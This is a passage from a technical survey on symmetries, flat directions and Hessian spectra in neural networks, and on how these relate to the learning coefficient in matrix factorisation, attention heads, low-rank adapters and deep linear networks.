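In a transformer, k is the number of tokens, and it must be smaller than H. A feedforward layer of LLaMA-2 7B has H = 11,008 channels, so the construction could protect at most 11,007 tokens, or roughly 8,000 words.

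### Degeneracy in the hidden activations

A network can also have free directions on a large dataset if its hidden layers use less than their full capacity. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) describe three ways this can happen and say their list is probably incomplete. They hope removing the redundant parameters will make the network's computation easier to see.

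If a layer's activations lie in a proper subspace, there are numbers cⱼ, not all zero, such that the sum of cⱼaⱼ(x) is zero for every input x in the data, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j. Adding any multiple of the vector c to the incoming weights of a neuron in the next layer doesn't change the network's outputs on the data, so each linearly independent c gives one flat direction per neuron in the next layer. The same holds for the inputs. If 60 of the 784 pixels are black in every image, a first hidden layer of width 512 has 60 × 512 = 30,720 flat directions from these pixels alone.

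The gradients backpropagated to a layer may also lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Changing some combination of the layer's incoming signals then has no first-order effect on the output for any input in the data. Changing the weights that feed this combination gives one null direction per neuron of the previous layer, though these directions are not necessarily flat.

In the third case, several ReLU neurons fire on exactly the same data points. On these points they act as one linear block, so s synchronised neurons have s² flat directions, including their s rescalings. Similarly, if two attention heads of size 64 in the same layer always have the same attention pattern, their value and output matrices gain 2 × 64² = 8,192 flat directions in addition to the usual 4,096 per head.

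Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact cases to be common in real networks, so they also count approximate ones. Suppose the activations have root-mean-square size s along some direction. Moving a weight in the next layer by δ along this direction changes the output in proportion to sδ and raises the squared error in proportion to s²δ². If we tolerate an error of ε, the weight can move by about √ε/s, so the direction is effectively free when s is below √ε.

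Their effective parameter count is 2λ(n) with n = 1/ε, but they use the squared difference from the trained network's own outputs instead of the training loss. This lets them analyse a network that has not reached an optimum, and it excludes directions that change the function but leave the average loss the same. They leave open how to choose ε.

In an online discussion, Lucius Bushnaq nevertheless doubted that symmetries confined to one solution are informative, arguing that the quantities gradient descent conserves because of them are probably no more interesting than those from ordinary rescaling. A commenter objected that many interesting symmetries depend on the solution or the data and can change during training, giving as examples neurons that never fire, neurons that always fire and kinks that can slide. Bushnaq replied that the remark had already covered such cases, since neurons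 that never fire are an instance of low-dimensional activations and neurons that always fire are an instance of synchronisation. Sliding kinks seemed to Bushnaq to be a mixture of low-dimensional activations and gradients, though Bushnaq was unsure which weights the commenter meant to change.

The two positions are compatible. A conserved quantity only helps to locate a network along its flat directions, and the function does not depend on this location. The 2024 paper relies on the number of flat directions, which is more informative because it shows how many parameters the function needs.

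Later work has looked for directions that are free on only part of the data. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple components and tries to use as few as possible for each input. Removing a component has little effect on inputs that do not use it, so it is a degenerate direction on those inputs. The method finds these groups of inputs itself, whereas the earlier "data-refined" learning coefficient requires the researcher to choose a subset first. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) has a similar aim, but decomposes the loss landscape around a trained network.

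### Which directions survive on new data

Flat directions that depend only on the weights stay flat on every input. They come from zero outgoing weights, exact duplicates, cancelling pairs, hidden kinks, and later-layer neurons that the signs of their weights alone keep always on or always off. These directions belong to W0 for any input distribution, as long as the network computes the target function exactly.

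Other directions stay flat only while new inputs resemble the training data. If the corner pixels are black in every image from a source, changing their weights doesn't affect the network's output on those images, but it can on an image with a bright corner. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that weight decay reduces this risk. It pushes the weights on unused directions towards zero, so the network largely ignores input components it never saw in training. As with rescaling, the penalty also means that these directions are no longer flat in the training objective.

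Synchronised neurons are an intermediate case, since two neurons with different boundaries may agree only because no data point has yet fallen between those boundaries. If a given pair agrees on 60,000 inputs not used in training, we can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than one in 20,000 inputs from the same distribution.

Flat directions that exist only because the sample is small disappear as it grows. In the network with 100 tanh neurons, each new example removes 11 of the 880 directions in Zhao and colleagues' family, and none remain at 100 examples. The full solution surface typically loses only one dimension per example, so some flat directions remain until there are about 1,100 examples.

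Changing the weights of two sigmoid neurons can preserve their combined output at one input but change it at another. Let σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and suppose the output is initially σ(0·x) + σ(0·x), which is 1 for every x. Raising the second neuron's incoming weight from 0 to 1 and lowering the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.538 keeps the output at 1 when x = 1, but lowers it to 0.538 when x = −1.

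Zhao and colleagues measured the same effect with transformations they trained to preserve the outputs on chosen inputs. For a sigmoid network with one chosen input, the 95th-percentile change in output was 0.004% of the typical output size on that input and 11% on fresh inputs. For a tanh network with 24 chosen inputs, the figures were 0.08% and 0.36%. The tanh network's smaller change on fresh inputs does not show that its symmetry generalises better, because its weights moved by only about 1.5%, compared with 12% in the sigmoid network.

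They also edited one layer of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, while trying to keep its outputs on a 16-token passage unchanged. The edit changed the model's output scores by about 1.5 parts per million on that passage and 22 parts per million on unrelated articles.

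## What the Hessian of a trained network shows

At an optimum, every flat direction is a null direction of the Hessian, whether it comes from the architecture, the particular solution or a small sample. The number of zero eigenvalues is therefore an upper limit on the number of independent flat directions, and it can be found without listing the symmetries. Researchers have found that most Hessian eigenvalues of a trained network are close to zero, but they disagree about why.

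### The typical spectrum

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed all the Hessian eigenvalues of small ReLU classifiers after training and found a cluster around zero and a few much larger ones. In one experiment, networks with 18 to 434 parameters learned to separate two Gaussian clouds of points in the plane. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and enlarging the network only added more eigenvalues near zero. Widening the clouds until they overlapped made the two large eigenvalues grow. The paper concludes that the large eigenvalues depend on the data and the cluster near zero depends on the size of the model. A few eigenvalues were slightly negative, so training had not quite reached a minimum.

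*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) credits this early work with also observing that the number of large eigenvalues often equals the number of classes. It warns that these networks had only thousands of parameters, so the pattern might not hold for larger ones.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues for language models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 120 billion parameters. The method repeatedly multiplies the Hessian by a vector, which requires only gradients at slightly shifted weights. The estimated spectrum of Pythia-160M, the smallest model, had isolated large eigenvalues when the shift was between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With a shift of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻², these eigenvalues disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. The larger Pythia model gave a stable spectrum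 over the same range of shifts.

The Hessian of OpenAI's open-weight 120-billion-parameter model had very large negative eigenvalues on short passages of text, so the model was not at a minimum of the loss on those passages. Granziol and Juarev call this result only indicative. They used ten multiplications, which yield at most ten points of the distribution for each starting vector, far too few to distinguish exact zeros from small eigenvalues. Away from an optimum, even an exact symmetry can have curvature along its generator, so the model's architectural symmetries need not appear as zeros in its Hessian.

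### Zeros from a small sample

The Hessian of the average loss is the sum of two matrices. The first, the Gauss-Newton matrix, depends on how fast the outputs change with the weights and equals the Fisher matrix for squared error and for softmax with log loss. The second contains the second derivatives of the outputs, multiplied by the slope of the loss. Under squared error, this second matrix is zero when the network fits every example perfectly.

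The rank of the Gauss-Newton matrix is at most the number of equations counted in the previous section, one per example and independent output. A network with 784 inputs, 70 hidden neurons and 10 softmax outputs, 9 of them independent, has 55,660 parameters. On 1,000 examples the rank is at most 9,000, so at least 83% of the eigenvalues are zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), a follow-up to the first measurements, used this argument to partly explain why so many of the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero.

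Arjevani (2026) objects in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the mass of eigenvalues near zero remains when examples far outnumber parameters. It also remains in the Hessian of the expected loss, where the bound on the rank no longer implies any zero eigenvalues. A small sample can produce many zeros, but the mass near zero also needs another explanation.

### ReLU as a broken symmetry

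Kühn and Rosenow attribute most of the small eigenvalues to symmetries that are exact in a linear network but only approximate in a ReLU network. They first test this on a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons, 3 outputs and no biases, which gives 460 weights. The network learns to reproduce a "teacher" network of the same shape with random weights, so the teacher's weights are an exact optimum.

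Without an activation function, the network multiplies its input by a 3 × 20 matrix, and the Hessian has 60 positive eigenvalues and 400 zeros. The 400 null directions are the generators of the group GL(20), which acts between the two layers. Kühn and Rosenow construct mutually perpendicular generators from the singular vectors of the two weight matrices.

They then introduce the nonlinearity gradually. Their activation function leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 1 − ε, so ε = 0 gives the linear network and ε = 1 gives ReLU. It can be written as

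g(z) = (1 − ε/2)·z + (ε/2)·|z|.

For Gaussian inputs, the Hessian at the optimum splits in a similar way:

H = (1 − ε/2)²·H_lin + (ε/2)²·H_abs,

where H_lin belongs to the linear network and H_abs to a network with the same weights and |z| as its activation. There are no mixed terms, because reversing the sign of the input reverses the derivatives of the linear part but not those of the absolute-value part, so their products average to zero. On the 400 old null directions H_lin is zero, and the eigenvalues there grow as ε² from zero. Twenty of them, the rescalings, stay at zero for every ε. Physicists call the other 380 pseudo-Goldstone modes, directions that would be free if a symmetry were not slightly broken.

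At ε = 1, H_lin and H_abs both have weight 1/4, so a small coefficient cannot explain why the 380 eigenvalues are low. They are low partly because of how the curvature is distributed. H_lin and H_abs have the same trace, since each squared derivative is the same for z and |z|. But H_lin concentrates its trace in 60 directions, whereas H_abs can spread its trace over as many as 440. The average curvature in the 60 directions is therefore at least 19/3, or about 6, times the average in the 380. For N inputs, N hidden neurons and C outputs, this ratio is at least (N − 1)/C, which is about 51 for N = 512 and C = 10. This agrees with the ReLU spectrum that Kühn and Rosenow computed, in which only a small gap separates the two groups of eigenvalues.

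A broken symmetry also affects complexity differently from an exact one. For the linear network, λ is 30, half the number of positive eigenvalues. For the ReLU network, it is 220, because each of the 380 weakly curved directions adds 1/2 in the limit of large n. With less data, some of these directions have no noticeable effect, so λ(n) can be much lower. The small eigenvalues therefore support the view that approximate flatness matters at real dataset sizes, even though their explanation starts from the architecture.

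### Whether the overlap could be chance

Kühn and Rosenow tested the explanation by measuring how much of each eigenvector of the ReLU Hessian lies in the null space of the linear network, which they call the symmetry subspace. They measured this overlap as the squared length of the eigenvector's projection onto the subspace, which is 1 for a vector inside the subspace and 0 for a vector perpendicular to it.

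A high overlap is weak evidence, because the subspace is so large. In a linear network with layer widths 784-512-512-10, the symmetry groups of the two hidden layers account for 2 × 512² = 524,288 directions, or 78% of the number of parameters. The whole null space is larger, because the network computes a 10 × 784 matrix, so only 7,840 directions change its function and 98.8% do not. A random vector would have an average overlap of 0.988 with this null space.

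To account for this, Kühn and Rosenow report the chance level in each experiment and base their argument on the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, whose overlap is low even though it would be high by chance.

| Network | Chance level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer student, 460 weights | 0.87 | Near 0 for the 60 leading eigenvectors apart from a few outliers, near 1 for the rest |
| Three-layer student, 860 weights | 0.93 | About 0.2 for the leading eigenvectors, near 1 for the rest |
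| CIFAR-10 classifier, 410,880 weights | 0.998 | Near 0 for the 900 leading eigenvectors apart from nine outliers |
| Convolutional student, 201 weights | 0.055 | Near 1 for the 11 smallest eigenvalues |

The outliers have a separate cause. ReLU outputs are never negative, so the average derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights is not zero, which adds one large eigenvalue per independent output. In a solvable case with one output and very many neurons, the leading eigenvector lies half inside the symmetry subspace.

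The CIFAR-10 classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes. It has two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons and reaches 53% accuracy, as expected for a network without convolutions. Kühn and Rosenow rescaled the 100 directions in which the images vary most to equal variance, and treated the other 2,972 directions as constant in the linear comparison. The softmax leaves nine independent outputs, so this comparison has 100 × 9 = 900 curved directions. The overlaps of the leading eigenvectors were hundreds to thousands of standard deviations below chance.

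They could compute only the 5,000 leading eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the 900 curved directions. The other 405,880 eigenvectors cover the remaining 5%, so their average overlap must be about 0.9999. This follows from the 95% coverage and is not separate evidence, because the overlaps of all the eigenvectors always add up to the dimension of the subspace. With the images' original variances, the coverage was 88% and the transition was gradual.

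These results rule out a random arrangement, but a random direction is a weak baseline. The comparison network has the trained weights, and its input data has the same dominant image directions, so the two Hessians would probably agree somewhat under many explanations. A stricter test would compare the overlaps with those for a linear network that has the same data but different weights.

The name "symmetry subspace" is also stronger than the count supports, since only 32,768 of the subspace's 409,980 dimensions (8%) come from the groups between layers. Another 350,336 are changes to the first weight matrix that the later layers cancel, which is possible because 128 hidden signals feed only nine independent outputs. The low-variance image directions contribute 26,748, and the softmax contributes 128. The experiment shows that the strongly curved directions of the ReLU network lie close to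 those of its linear version, but the claim that most of the other directions are remnants of a group is an interpretation.

The convolutional experiment avoids the problem of chance because its symmetry subspace is small. Its linear network has 11 filter weights and 190 output weights. When the filter wraps around the edges of the input, the network has 11 continuous symmetries. Without wrapping, only the overall rescaling remains a symmetry, but the eigenvectors of the 11 smallest eigenvalues still lie almost entirely in the span of the original symmetry directions. This is the clearest evidence that breaking a symmetry leaves small eigenvalues. However, the weights are random rather than trained, and the input's edges, rather than an activation function, break the symmetry.

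### Symmetric minima and symmetric data

In papers from 2020 and 2021, Arjevani and Field used permutation symmetry to derive Hessian spectra for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. This symmetry is discrete, but it can still force many eigenvalues to be equal.

Take a network with d Gaussian inputs and d hidden neurons whose outputs are simply added, and let the target be ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x_d). At the optimum where neuron i reads only input i, renumbering the inputs and the neurons in the same way changes nothing. The Hessian therefore has the same form after renumbering, and a renumbered eigenvector is again an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. For squared error, a formula that Arjevani gives for the first layer leads to two large groups of equal eigenvalues:

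- ½ − 1/π, or about 0.18, which occurs (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 times
- ½ + 1/π, or about 0.82, which occurs d(d − 3)/2 times

With d = 100, these two values account for 9,701 of the 10,000 eigenvalues. The other 299 include 100 eigenvalues of about 50, which grow in proportion to d. So a network with no continuous symmetries can still have the typical spectrum, with a few large eigenvalues and many that are small only in comparison.

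This derivation is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's account. Without the ReLU, the function depends only on the sum of the neurons' weight vectors. The eigenvectors of the 9,701 small eigenvalues all leave this sum unchanged, so they are null directions of the linear network. This explains why their curvature is low, and permutation symmetry explains why it takes only two values.

In deeper networks this method often fails, because the Hessian can have repeated eigenvalues even when the weights at an optimum are not symmetric under any renumbering. Arjevani now looks for symmetries of the network's derivatives and combines them with symmetries of the data. For example, the 18-parameter network from 2016 has 16 parameters without its two output biases, and at the optima that training reaches, its Hessian then has ten zero eigenvalues and three pairs of equal positive ones. Restoring the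 biases adds two zeros and splits two of the pairs. The pair with the largest value becomes the two isolated eigenvalues that Sagun and colleagues saw.

Arjevani also finds that architectural symmetries generally account for a vanishing fraction of the exact zeros. With two hidden layers of width 100 and the same target as above, the network has 20,301 parameters, and at least 10,200 eigenvalues are zero at a family of optima. Only 200 of these zeros come from rescaling. The others exist because all the weights of the second hidden layer are positive at these optima, so its neurons always fire and have the symmetries of a linear layer.

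Arjevani also shows that a wide network with random weights has most of its Hessian eigenvalues near zero before training, so many near-zero eigenvalues do not by themselves indicate a well-trained solution. A second result of Arjevani is that the average loss over a continuous distribution of inputs can have curvature from the kink in ReLU that software misses, because software computes second derivatives example by example and finds zero on both sides of the kink. For example, the average of ReLU(x − w) over a standard Gaussian x has the second derivative exp(−w²/2)/√(2π) in w, but software returns zero for every sample. The missing curvature does not matter if the network fits the data perfectly under squared error, because its contribution is multiplied by the error, but it may matter for a classifier with 53% accuracy.

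### Features and the weight penalty

Ersoy and colleagues ask why any direction has curvature. They divide a task into features, each of which requires the network's function to match one number. What they call a contingent symmetry preserves the features imposed so far but may change the function in other ways. Each additional independent feature removes one such symmetry and raises the rank of the Hessian and of the Fisher matrix by one. They show this analytically in a minimal linear model and numerically in deep linear networks. By this count, the 900 curved directions in the CIFAR-10 comparison correspond to the 900 entries of a linear map from 100 inputs to 9 outputs.

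They also warn that a penalty on the squared weights adds curvature along symmetry directions that are unrelated to the task. For the single neuron with the loss (wq − 1)² + 0.01(w² + q²), one minimum is at w = q = √0.99, where the Hessian's eigenvalues are 3.96 and 0.04. The smaller eigenvalue is the curvature along the rescaling direction, which is still an exact null direction of the Fisher matrix.

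Leaving the penalty out of the Hessian does not fully remove its effect. At the same point, the Hessian of (wq − 1)² alone has an eigenvalue of 0.02 in the rescaling direction, because the penalty has moved the optimum to where the original loss has a nonzero gradient. Kühn and Rosenow trained their CIFAR-10 network with a penalty of 10⁻⁴ and omitted it from the Hessian. At an exact optimum of the penalised loss, the rescaling directions would therefore have eigenvalues of 0.0002 instead of zero.

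### Sharpness depends on the position in the orbit

The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues can change in size even when the network's function does not. For example, the function stays the same if we multiply the incoming weights of a ReLU layer by α > 0 and divide its outgoing weights by α. But the second derivatives with respect to two incoming weights are divided by α², those with respect to two outgoing weights are multiplied by α², and the mixed ones stay the same. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this dependence on scaling to criticise the idea that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones.

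This is why the single neuron's nonzero eigenvalue at (α, 1/α) is 2(α² + 1/α²), which has no upper limit. Dinh and colleagues prove that, from any minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network where the Hessian is not zero, moving along the orbit can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

Measuring flatness by volume has the opposite defect. For example, the low-loss strip along the neuron's whole hyperbola has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers is infinitely flat in this sense. The learning coefficient avoids this problem because it uses a bounded region and only the exponent of ε.

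Their argument rules out comparing the raw sharpness of two networks, but some related quantities are the same along the whole orbit:

| Quantity for the single neuron | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue and trace | 4 | 200.02 |
| Rank of the Hessian | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in the product v = wq | 2 | 2 |
| Largest curvature for relative changes of the weights | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest trace anywhere on the orbit | 4 | 4 |
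| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Rescaling multiplies the Hessian on both sides by an invertible diagonal matrix, which preserves the rank and the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. Half the rank is a lower bound on λ. The fourth row measures each step as a fraction of the weight it changes, so multiplying the weight by a constant has no effect. The smallest trace on the orbit depends on the function, so one can use it to compare functions. For the target c·ReLU(x) with positive c, it is 4c.

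The product of the nonzero eigenvalues, a possible measure of volume once the flat directions are removed, is not invariant either. For the single neuron, it equals the largest eigenvalue. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) studies how this product changes when one neuron is split into several that together compute the same function. If the neuron has one incoming and one outgoing weight and the original Hessian has no null direction, splitting the neuron into two with equal outgoing weights leaves the product unchanged. Dividing the outgoing weight 9 to 1 instead multiplies the product by 1.64.

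The distinction between large and near-zero eigenvalues depends on scale too. Two separate neurons that each compute ReLU(x) on their own input can have eigenvalues of 4 and 200 solely because they are scaled differently. More generally, Arjevani points out that eigenvalues depend on how we measure distance between parameters, whereas the null space does not. In a network trained on handwritten digits, changing this measure turned narrow bands of almost equal eigenvalues into the usual scattered clusters. The overlaps that Kühn and Rosenow report also depend on this measure, because rescaling the neurons changes which eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues and which directions are perpendicular to the symmetry subspace.

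## When counting symmetries gives the learning coefficient

The simplest estimate of λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group. This symmetry count depends only on the architecture. For the single neuron that learns ReLU(x), it gives the correct value, (2 − 1)/2 = 1/2. In many other cases λ is smaller than the symmetry count, and two general inequalities help explain why.

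### Bounds from the Hessian and from W0

At an optimum of an analytic loss, the local λ satisfies

rank of the Hessian ≤ 2λ ≤ p − dim W0,

where dim W0 is the largest dimension that W0 has in every neighbourhood of the optimum.

The upper bound on λ comes from the volume of a tube around W0. K is zero on W0 and never negative, so its gradient is also zero there, and at distance s from W0, K is at most Cs² for some constant C. Every parameter within √(ε/C) of W0 therefore has K ≤ ε. Around a smooth d-dimensional piece of W0, these parameters fill a tube. Its cross-section has p − d dimensions, so its volume is proportional to ε^((p−d)/2). The region K ≤ ε contains this tube, so its volume cannot shrink faster than the tube's as ε goes to zero, and λ is at most (p − d)/2.

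Muta and Imaizumi prove the lower bound in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*. They use the splitting lemma, which provides coordinates u and v near the optimum such that

K = |u|² + R(v).

Here u has as many entries as the Hessian has positive eigenvalues, and R is a non-negative function whose second derivatives are zero at the optimum. R(v) is the minimum value of K near the optimum when the coordinates along the null directions are held fixed. Exactly one nearby point attains this minimum, because K has positive curvature in the other directions. K grows quadratically around that point, and a further change of coordinates makes the increase equal to |u|². Since R is never negative, K ≤ ε implies |u| ≤ √ε. The volume of the region where K ≤ ε is therefore at most proportional to ε^(rank/2), so 2λ is at least the rank of the Hessian.

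Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, use a version of the same lemma to show that λ is exactly half the rank plus the learning coefficient of R. This extra term disappears only if R is zero everywhere near the optimum. W0 is then the smooth surface u = 0, whose dimension is p minus the rank, and all three quantities in the chain are equal. At a singularity, the upper bound can still be exact while the lower one is not:

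| Loss and optimum | Hessian rank | 2λ | p − dim W0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (xy − 1)² at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (xy)² at the origin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (xy(x + y))² at the origin | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| x⁴ at zero | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 128 tanh neurons with target zero, all weights zero | 0 | 11.3 | 128 |

The lower bound depends on the loss being smooth. Muta and Imaizumi also compared Hessian eigenvalues with estimates of λ in small ReLU networks, and the results did not clearly support the inequality.

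W0 contains the whole orbit of each of its points under a symmetry group. If the group has dimension g and W0 contains orbits of dimension g arbitrarily close to the optimum, then dim W0 is at least g. Since λ is at most (p − dim W0)/2, the symmetry count (p − g)/2 is then an upper bound on λ.

### Factorising a matrix

Matrix factorisation is the best case for studying the error, because it has a large symmetry group and its λ is known exactly. Let A and B be N × H matrices with H ≤ N, and suppose ABᵀ must reproduce an N × N matrix C of rank r ≤ H. The loss is the squared error summed over all N² entries. This is a linear network with N inputs, H hidden units and N outputs. The columns of B hold the hidden units' incoming weights, and the columns of A hold their outgoing weights. The network has 2NH parameters and its symmetry group GL(H) has dimension H², so the symmetry count is (2NH −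 H²)/2.

If r = H, the count is correct. Both A and B must then have rank H, and exactly one element of GL(H) carries any given solution to any other, so W0 is a single smooth orbit of dimension H². Small changes to A and B move the product in 2NH − H² independent directions. This number is both the dimension of the surface of rank-H matrices and the rank of the Hessian, so both ends of the chain agree.

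Aoyagi and Watanabe determined λ and m for all widths and ranks in 2005. In the square case their result is

λ = (H + r)(4N − H − r)/8, with m = 1,

if H + r is even. If H + r is odd, λ is larger by 1/8 and m = 2. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) recalculates some cases and obtains the same values.

A and B together have 16 parameters when N = 4 and H = 2. The table describes the balanced solution, which divides each nonzero singular value of C evenly between A and B and sets all unused columns to zero.

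| Rank of C | Hessian rank | Dimension of the orbit | dim W0 | λ | m | Symmetry count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 |

In every row, λ equals (16 − dim W0)/2, so the upper bound is exact. Counting symmetries gives the wrong λ for ranks 1 and 0 because W0 has more dimensions than the group.

For rank 0, the condition ABᵀ = 0 means that every row of A is perpendicular to every row of B. Because the rows are vectors in the plane, the solutions form three sheets. In two of them, one matrix is zero and the other is arbitrary, which leaves eight free numbers. In the third, all rows of A are multiples of one vector and all rows of B are multiples of a perpendicular one. This sheet has nine free numbers, four multiples for each matrix and one for the direction of the first vector, so it determines λ. All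 three sheets meet at the origin, where the orbit is a single point because every group element maps zero matrices to zero matrices.

For rank 1, one hidden unit can reproduce C and the other is surplus. Up to symmetry, either the incoming or the outgoing weights of the surplus unit must be zero. The solutions therefore form two six-dimensional sheets that meet at the balanced solution, and m = 2 because the sheets tie for the largest dimension.

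Subtracting the actual dimension of the orbit at the balanced solution instead of H² makes the estimate worse, since it gives 6.5 for rank 1 and 8 for rank 0. It becomes useful in combination with the Hessian. Let o be the dimension of the orbit and h the rank of the Hessian. The orbit directions add nothing to λ, and each curved direction adds 1/2. Each of the other null directions adds at most 1/4, because a non-negative loss with no second-order term has no third-order term either, so it rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance. Together this gives

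λ ≤ h/2 + (p − o − h)/4 = (p − o + h)/4.

The bound is 6 for rank 2, 5 for rank 1 and 4 for rank 0, so it is exact for ranks 2 and 1 and close for rank 0.

When N is much larger than H, the exact formula is close to N(H + r)/2, so each hidden unit that the target needs contributes about N to λ, and each surplus unit about N/2. A needed unit has 2N weights that matter, whereas a surplus unit has no effect if either its N incoming or its N outgoing weights are zero. The symmetry count assigns about N to each unit of either kind.

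The local λ can also differ between optima that compute the same function. Muta and Imaizumi consider a linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs whose target has rank 1. If the surplus unit has zero incoming weights and nonzero outgoing ones, λ is 7. If the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming ones are not, λ is 10.5, because ten weights must stay at zero to keep the unit from affecting the output, instead of three. If both sets are zero, as in the balanced solution, λ is again 7. W0 is smooth near the two unbalanced optima, so λ there is exactly half the Hessian rank, which is 14 at the first and 21 at the second. The symmetry count gives (26 − 4)/2 = 11 at all three optima, so it can be wrong even where W0 is smooth.

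These formulas require the rank r of the target. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that this is a problem in model selection, because choosing H by comparing free energies requires a penalty that depends on the unknown r. The exact rank can also mislead at finite n, when small singular values are hard to tell from zero. For example, if a 4 × 4 target has singular values 1, 0.001, 0 and 0, λ is 6 for H = 2, but with far fewer than a million data points λ(n) is closer to 5, the value for rank 1.

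### Attention heads and low-rank adapters

If the rest of the network is fixed, learning the query-key product of an attention head is a factorisation problem. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a transformer that processes graphs. Only the query and key matrices are trained, and the training labels come from a "teacher" head whose query-key product has rank r. Their paper, *Symmetries and Singularities*, proves that the formula above gives λ at the balanced solution, where N is the length of the token vectors and H is the head size.

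For vectors of length 768 and a head of size 64, counting symmetries gives λ = 47,104, which is correct if the teacher's product has the full rank of 64. If the rank is only 10, λ is about 27,732, so the symmetry count is far too high and half the rank of the Hessian, 7,630, is far too low.

The theorem assumes that every small change to the product alters the attention pattern on some input. Layer normalisation without a bias violates this assumption. All the token vectors it produces are perpendicular to one fixed direction, so the part of the product that acts on this direction has no effect. N becomes 767 in the formula, which lowers λ by 64 at full rank. The formula does not apply with rotary encoding, because the scores then depend on more than the plain product. Varadarajan and colleagues do not test their values by experiment.

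Low-rank adaptation adds a trainable product BA to a frozen weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, counting symmetries gives a λ of 65,408. If the task needs only a rank-4 correction, the factorisation formula gives 40,910. An adapter of rank 4 would have a λ of 16,376, so the surplus capacity still carries a large penalty in the limit, though about half of what the symmetry count implies.

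Ferry and colleagues ask when this formula applies to an adapter inside a network. They approximate the network as linear in the correction and assume a single output and a target that the adapter can represent. The correction's effect on the output then depends on the activations entering the layer and on how sensitive the output is to each signal leaving it, both of which vary over the data. Some nonzero matrices may leave the output unchanged on every input. The formula still holds if none of these matrices is the difference between a possible correction and the true one. This is guaranteed if each of them has a rank above the sum of the adapter's rank and the true correction's rank.

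Their smallest example has a 2 × 2 correction of rank 1, with entries bᵢaⱼ, whose true value is 1 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere. There are four parameters and one rescaling, so the symmetry count is (4 − 1)/2 = 3/2. This equals λ if the data determine all four entries. If the data determine every entry except the top right one, λ is 1, because changing that entry adds a flat direction. If they determine only the two diagonal entries, the conditions for an optimum are a₁b₁ = 1 and a₂b₂ = 0. Then λ is still 1, but m rises to 2 because the solutions of a₂b₂ = 0 form two lines that cross in the (a₂, b₂) plane. The architecture and its symmetries are the same in all three cases, and the true correction always has the full rank of the adapter, so full rank does not guarantee that the symmetry count is correct.

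More generally, if κ independent first-order changes of the correction at a balanced solution cannot be detected from the data, λ there is at least κ/4 below the factorisation value. The true correction may not dominate the free energy. In an example with 3 × 3 matrices and an adapter of rank 2, the true correction has rank 1, but certain corrections of rank 2 cannot be distinguished from it using the data. At one of these, λ is 3, the same as at the true correction, but the multiplicity is 3 instead of 2, so this rank-2 correction dominates.

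In experiments with small networks and transformers, Ferry and colleagues found that the visible directions differ greatly between layers, and that a layer can have many invisible matrices but none of low enough rank to matter. An adapter's λ therefore depends on the frozen network around it and on the data.

### Deep linear networks

With more than two matrices in the product, the symmetry count can be wrong by a larger factor. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, prove that 2λ equals p − dim W0 for a product of any number of matrices with target zero. They call such networks "mildly singular" because the crossings between sheets do not lower λ any further, unlike a crossing of three lines. They also show that p − dim W0 does not depend on the order of the layer widths.

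Take L square layers of width n, with n a multiple of L. For target zero, the dimension of W0 leads to

λ = n²(L + 1)/(4L).

For target zero, λ is n²/2 with one layer, 3n²/8 with two, and approaches n²/4 as the depth grows. Counting symmetries gives n²/2 at every depth, because each additional layer adds n² parameters and n² symmetries. If the target has full rank, every layer must be invertible, W0 is smooth, and λ matches the count of n²/2. With ten layers of width 100, λ is 5,000 for a full-rank target and 2,750 for target zero.

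In 2024, Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any depth, layer widths and target rank. *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes these networks as the most realistic models whose learning coefficients are known, which makes them a benchmark for sampling-based estimates. A follow-up by Aoyagi, *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, also covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

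### Singularities that do not change the count

Counting symmetries still gives the correct λ at some singularities. Graziani shows this in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* for polynomial networks, whose activation function is a power such as z³. The functions that such a network can compute form a curved surface in the space of polynomials. This surface can have singularities of its own, where one might expect λ to drop.

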